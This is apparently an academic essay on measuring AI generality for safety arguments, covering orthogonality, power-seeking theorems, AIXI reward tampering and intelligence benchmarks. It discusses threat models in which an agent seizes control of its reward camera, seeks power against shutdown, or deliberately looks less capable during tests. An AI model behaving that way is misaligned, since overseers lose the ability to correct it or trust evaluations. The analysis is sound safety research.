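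The Legg–Hutter score can't define the levels of intelligence in this thesis, because it measures every agent by the examiner's reward. Only agents that act as if they wanted that reward can score near the top, so the thesis is false on that measure. We could instead call two copies of a planning program equally intelligent if they differ only in their goals, but that wouldn't tell us how to compare a paperclip maker and a stamp collector that use different planners.

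The argument for risk doesn't need that comparison, only the claim that for almost any goal, including bad ones, there could be an agent that pursues it far more effectively than people do. That claim compares only agents judged by the same goal. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds some support for it in reinforcement learning. Designers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward that isn't too rare, and even sophisticated models can learn to maximise something as simple as a game score. Dung leaves open whether designers have the same freedom with systems that can solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only certain goals produce such broad ability in training, ability and goals are partly linked.

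*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and goals are linked in living things, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" for this reason. This argument is about how intelligence evolved, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Still, it suggests that an agent will be most capable at what its own goals have led it to practice, so a test based entirely on other people's goals could underestimate it.

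Many people also want the orthogonality thesis to establish more than a bare possibility. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the discussion shifts from a modest claim about what is theoretically possible to a stronger one, and so exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Estimating that chance requires knowing which agents people are likely to build, and no measure of intelligence contains that information.

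### Does the argument switch between two kinds of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means *general* intelligence, here at a level that exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. In the second, it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example.

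If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow. If both are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a mind that surpasses people in every domain should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the premise about control becomes doubtful. For example, AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but poses no threat, because it only evaluates Go positions and moves.

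Müller and Cannon imagine a successor to AlphaGo called AlphaGo+++. People who worry about AI risk suppose that such a system could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an agent could consider changing its final goal but would have no reason to do so. The agent needs some criterion for deciding, and until it has changed its goal, that criterion is the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will usually find that switching would lead to fewer paperclips.

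There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy paperclips unless it adopts a new goal, and promises to make 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser therefore gets more paperclips by giving up its goal of maximising them. Because of such cases, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong orthogonality thesis, that nearly any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in every environment, from a weak one, that they are compatible in some environment. Its counterexamples apply only to the strong thesis.

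Häggström also accepts that the reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. Dung thinks that even a strong philosophical link between moral judgement and motivation wouldn't make us safe. Some philosophers hold that nobody sincerely judges an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. They would say that a machine that writes excellent ethics papers and then kills without hesitation was never making genuine moral judgements, but that description wouldn't change how the machine behaves.

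The same distinction limits what we can learn by asking a model about its intentions. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but weaker evidence of what a more capable agent would do.

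I think Häggström and Dung are right about goals, but the question about AlphaGo still matters for measuring intelligence. To look beyond the board, an agent needs competence in a wider range of situations, such as those that involve power supplies and people, but it doesn't need to revise its final goal. AlphaGo is extremely capable if the tasks are Go positions, and almost useless if they include keeping its own computer running. A claim that an agent is dangerously intelligent therefore has to specify the tasks.

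### Why capable agents might seek power

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad points out that this conflates a claim about what would help agents achieve their goals with a claim about what agents will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

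The claim that power would be useful to agents doesn't depend on a measure of intelligence. Predicting that agents will seek power requires an assumption about their competence, since an agent has to notice that power would be useful and be able to get it. The prediction also requires some distribution over the goals that agents have.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make both precise for environments with a finite number of states. They take "highly intelligent" to mean optimal, so the agent follows a best policy for its reward function. They then define the *power* of a state s as

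power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and the average is over possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives one random reward forever. A state from which the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, the power is 0.9.

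The result depends on the distribution over reward functions. For example, if only the shutdown state ever carries a reward, that state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore count the ways of rearranging rewards among states. Suppose state A offers every option that state B does, and possibly more, ignoring the names of the states those options lead to. Then, for any distribution over reward functions, at least as many rearrangements give A more power than B as give it less.

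*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game Pac-Man. The player can be killed by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and survival is better in the other four.

None of this involves general intelligence, because the agent's policy only has to be optimal in one environment and could be useless everywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli show that the policy needn't even be optimal, as long as the decision procedure is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Choosing at random qualifies, since a random player picks survival two times out of three. But a random player is hardly a threat, because if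 one action in five is fatal at every step, it survives ten steps only about 11 percent of the time. The theorem explains why an agent might lean towards survival, but the argument for danger also requires that the agent be good at surviving when people try to switch it off.

Another problem with counting goals is that the result depends on how many states an outcome is divided into. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. Suppose there is one shutdown state and two others, with independent random rewards. Shutdown is then the best state for a third of goals. If ten Dreamland states replace it, one of them is the best for 10/12 of goals, or 83 percent. Either most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see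 that its states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but it means giving up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Optimisation power had the same problem with a lamp that could be off in seven ways.

### Rankings that hold for many distributions

A better approach is to ask what is true under every distribution that reflects ignorance of an agent's goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) requires such a distribution to treat all outcomes alike, give some probability to every region of possible values, and give zero probability to agents that value every outcome equally. Under all such distributions, if one option offers everything another does and something extra, an agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If the option extends what the agent can bring about in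 every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Many options can't be ranked by power, however. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. A veto lets it exclude one and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest has an expected utility of 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the boost. An agent that wants one particular outcome gets 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost. We have no reason to expect one kind of agent over the other, so we can't say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power predicts agents' choices under all these distributions. Predictions are firmer for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty is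 useful for nearly any goal.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also finds that some tendencies remain when an agent's desires are random, including biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving its desires.

One could rank agents by intelligence in the same way, using every prior in some reasonable class, much as Majumdar allows a limited class of task distributions. For the coin game with a discount factor of 0.99, the class could contain every prior that gives fair and biased coins at least a quarter of the weight each. The agent that learns then outranks both the agent that always guesses 1 and the agent that always guesses 2, but those two can't be ranked against each other.

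### Which conclusions about AIXI survive a change of prior?

Some safety arguments use AIXI, or an agent much like it, to predict what very capable systems would do. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with its own source of reward. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses: the reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper marked 1 in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, it has a reason to keep control of the camera and to stop anyone who might take the paper away.

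Whether the test is worth trying depends on the prior, but less so as the discount factor approaches 1. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 a round by working, loses one round's reward by testing if the box hypothesis is true, and would earn 1 a round by controlling the camera if the camera hypothesis is true. With a discount factor of 0.99, the test lowers the agent's discounted average reward per round by 0.006 if the box hypothesis is true and raises it by 0.4 if the camera hypothesis is true. The test is therefore worth trying if the camera hypothesis has a probability above about 1.5 percent, which allows its program to be up to 6 bits longer than the program for the box hypothesis. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it can be 12 bits longer.

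A patient agent would therefore run the test under many priors, but not all of them. Switching machines can change program lengths by far more than 12 bits, and a dogmatic prior could make the agent expect zero reward forever if it touched the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that the agent has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis, so their conclusion is rightly about a class of priors.

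Other conclusions about idealised agents differ in how much they depend on the prior.

| Conclusion | Does it survive a change of prior? |
|---|---|
| AIXI does well at a particular learnable task | No, because a dogmatic prior can prevent it |
| AIXI tests whether it can control its reward | Only if the prior takes that possibility seriously and doesn't predict disaster |
| AIXI stops exploring too early in some environments | Yes, for every universal prior |
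| An agent that explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal ends up destroyed or incapacitated | Yes, but only if the true environment keeps it from getting close to the maximum value |
| An agent that leaves exploration to a mentor eventually does at least as well as the mentor | Yes, if the prior gives the true environment some weight |

The conclusions that still hold mostly concern the long run. A designer can use them to identify a flaw in a method, but not to predict when a real system would show it.

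### AIXI as part of its world

The AIXI model assumes that the agent is outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but knows that the game isn't simulating the player. Nothing that happens in the game can rewrite the player's policy. A real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world, and other things in the world can damage or reprogram it.

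The most direct remedy is to have AIXI predict its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, then picks the action with the best predicted results.

They prove that this can go wrong even in a very simple environment, where the agent presses 0 or 1 and gets that number as its reward. A person would see the pattern within a few rounds. But for some infinite sequences of presses, the joint predictor never settles on the rule. The probability it gives to all the rewards so far matching the presses falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive level, because one of the environments in the mixture copies the action as the reward.

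In the proof, an adversary chooses the presses. Wyeth and Hutter allow for this worst case because AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so its own behaviour doesn't fit any of its hypotheses. They don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce such a series of presses. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 removes the failure in environments without chance. Whether it also helps in environments with chance is an open problem.

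A more sophisticated version, *reflective AIXI*, uses a special kind of oracle that makes AIXI no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so the agent can model itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it. Its main weakness is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat the chance to improve its own software. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring instead proposed treating the agent as just some bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

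The Legg–Hutter score takes from AIXI the assumption that the agent is outside the world it acts on. An environment can give an agent no reward forever, but it can't switch the agent off, change its code or slow it down. An agent that needs a year of computation for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly.

Researchers still find AIXI useful despite these limitations. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that started work in 2026, uses variants of AIXI to describe risks and safeguards rather than to rank agents. It plans to carry the most promising safeguards over to language-model agents and test them there. Its researchers believe that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons become more like some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though they say this claim needs to be made more rigorous. They also want a model that includes traps, because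 they see the central problem as teaching an agent to act competently on our behalf without letting it corrupt the teaching.

Critics reply that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI's goal is reward itself, whereas developers use reward to produce the behaviour they want, and usually train in short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel. If they are right, a proof about AIXI suggests a hypothesis about real systems that still needs experimental confirmation.

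### Six requirements

Taken together, these arguments call for a measure of generality with the following properties.

- It states the tasks and the budget, because an agent can be superhuman at Go and unable to keep its own computer running.
- Its ordering holds across a set of reasonable priors, because nobody knows the right one and a single prior can produce almost any ranking.
- It separates competence from goals, because the orthogonality thesis concerns agents that are good at pursuing something we don't want.
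- It counts irreversible mistakes, because the disasters at issue are ones from which nobody recovers.
- It applies to agents that have limited computing power and are part of the world.
- It predicts success on new tasks, because a safety decision is about what an agent will do after the test.

The next table compares the main candidates from earlier sections with these requirements. "Ability scales" are the 18 scales that Zhou and colleagues used for language models, "breadth" is the central condition in Majumdar's definition of AGI, and MEG is maximum entropy goal-directedness.

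| Measure | Tasks and budget | Reasonable priors | Competence apart from goals | Irreversible mistakes | Bounded agents in the world | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg–Hutter score | Partly: all computable environments, but thinking is free | Unknown: nobody has compared ordinary machines | No: the examiner sets the reward | Yes: a trap lowers an agent's value | No: nothing can alter the agent | Unknown: nobody can compute it |
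| AIQ | Partly: random programs and fixed rounds, but thinking is free | Partly: stable under small changes to one machine | No: the examiner sets the reward | Yes: lost rewards lower the score | Partly: real programs can take the test, but from outside the world | Unknown: nobody has tried other kinds of task |
| Dominance | Partly: needs a class of environments, but no budget | Yes: all positive weights agree | No: it compares rewards | Yes: a trap lowers an agent's value | No: nothing can alter the agent | Rarely: most pairs have no order |
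| Strong asymptotic optimality | No: time is unlimited | Yes: the definition contains no prior | No: it compares rewards | No: an agent in a trap has nothing left to lose | No: it ignores computing costs and damage to the agent | No: it allows any finite delay |
| Ability scales | Yes: a tester can list the questions and fix the budget | Partly: they withstand a new mix of difficulty levels, but not a new scale | No: they assume that the agent tries | No: one wrong answer costs as much as another | Partly: they suit real systems, but only on separate questions | Yes: they did well on new tasks for language models |
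| Breadth | Yes: the definition includes both | Yes, if it must hold for a whole class of distributions | No: the tester defines success | Only if the performance measure penalises them | Partly: the budget is finite, but the agent stands apart | Yes, for tasks from the stated distribution |
| Chollet's measure | Partly: it counts knowledge and experience, but not computation | Partly: it depends on task weights and the machine | No: the tester defines skill | No: mistakes during learning carry no penalty | Partly: it suits real learners, but not damage to them | Unknown: nobody can compute it exactly |
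| Kosoy's g | Partly: it can charge for computation, but it picks beliefs to suit the agent | Partly: large gaps survive a change of machine | Yes: it looks for the goal that suits the agent best | Only if the chosen goal and beliefs include them | Partly: it can charge for computation, but the agent stands apart | No: solving one hard puzzle is enough |
| MEG | Partly: one environment and no budget | No: it covers only one environment | Partly: a low score can mean low skill or the wrong goal | Only if the chosen goal does | Partly: it works on observed behaviour, but ignores computing costs | No: it predicts actions, not success |

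No candidate meets all six. The ability scales have the best evidence on new tasks, but they may succeed partly because language models usually attempt whatever question people give them. A model that answered badly on purpose would get a low ability score, much as the silver collector scored badly when the reward was for gold.

Breadth is the easiest to improve. A tester could require breadth under a class of distributions, use a performance measure that heavily penalizes irreversible damage, and include tasks in which other agents can attack or modify the system. The tester would also have to give the agent a good reason to try, and then check whether it did. Checking is the hardest step, because an agent with its own goals may gain from looking less capable than it is.

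### Can alignment theory do without a general measure?

One could drop generality and test for the particular abilities that would make an agent dangerous. Dung notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity without being a superintelligence if it were superior in some strategically important domains. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument for existential risk but accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage. The power-seeking theorems also require competence in only one environment.

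A list of abilities avoids the problem of weights and can reveal a dangerous ability that an average would hide. Suppose we test two agents at breaking into computers, manipulating people and running long projects without supervision. The first scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and the second scores 0.5 on all three. The second has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4. But if a score of 0.8 at breaking into computers is enough to cause serious harm, the first agent is the dangerous one, and a separate limit on each ability would identify it. Testers can also debate each limit separately, using evidence about what an attack would require, without agreeing on how much hacking counts relative to manipulation.

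The best reply is that a list covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and only the abilities an agent has on the day of the test. Two agents can score the same on every item even though one could learn a missing skill in a day and the other never could. An agent with a wide range of skills is also harder to stop. Suppose defenders have an 80 percent chance of blocking each route to a harmful result, independently of the other routes. An agent that can use only one route has a 20 percent chance of finding it open, while an agent that can use any of five has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one open.

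Adding "learns new skills quickly" to the list would answer part of this objection, but then someone has to decide which new skills count and how much time, data and computation the agent may use to learn them. The result is again a measure of generality, though a much more limited one, because it covers a specified family of dangerous skills and doesn't require averaging over all computable environments. It can't replace the list, because an agent that learns nothing new may already know how to shut down a power grid.
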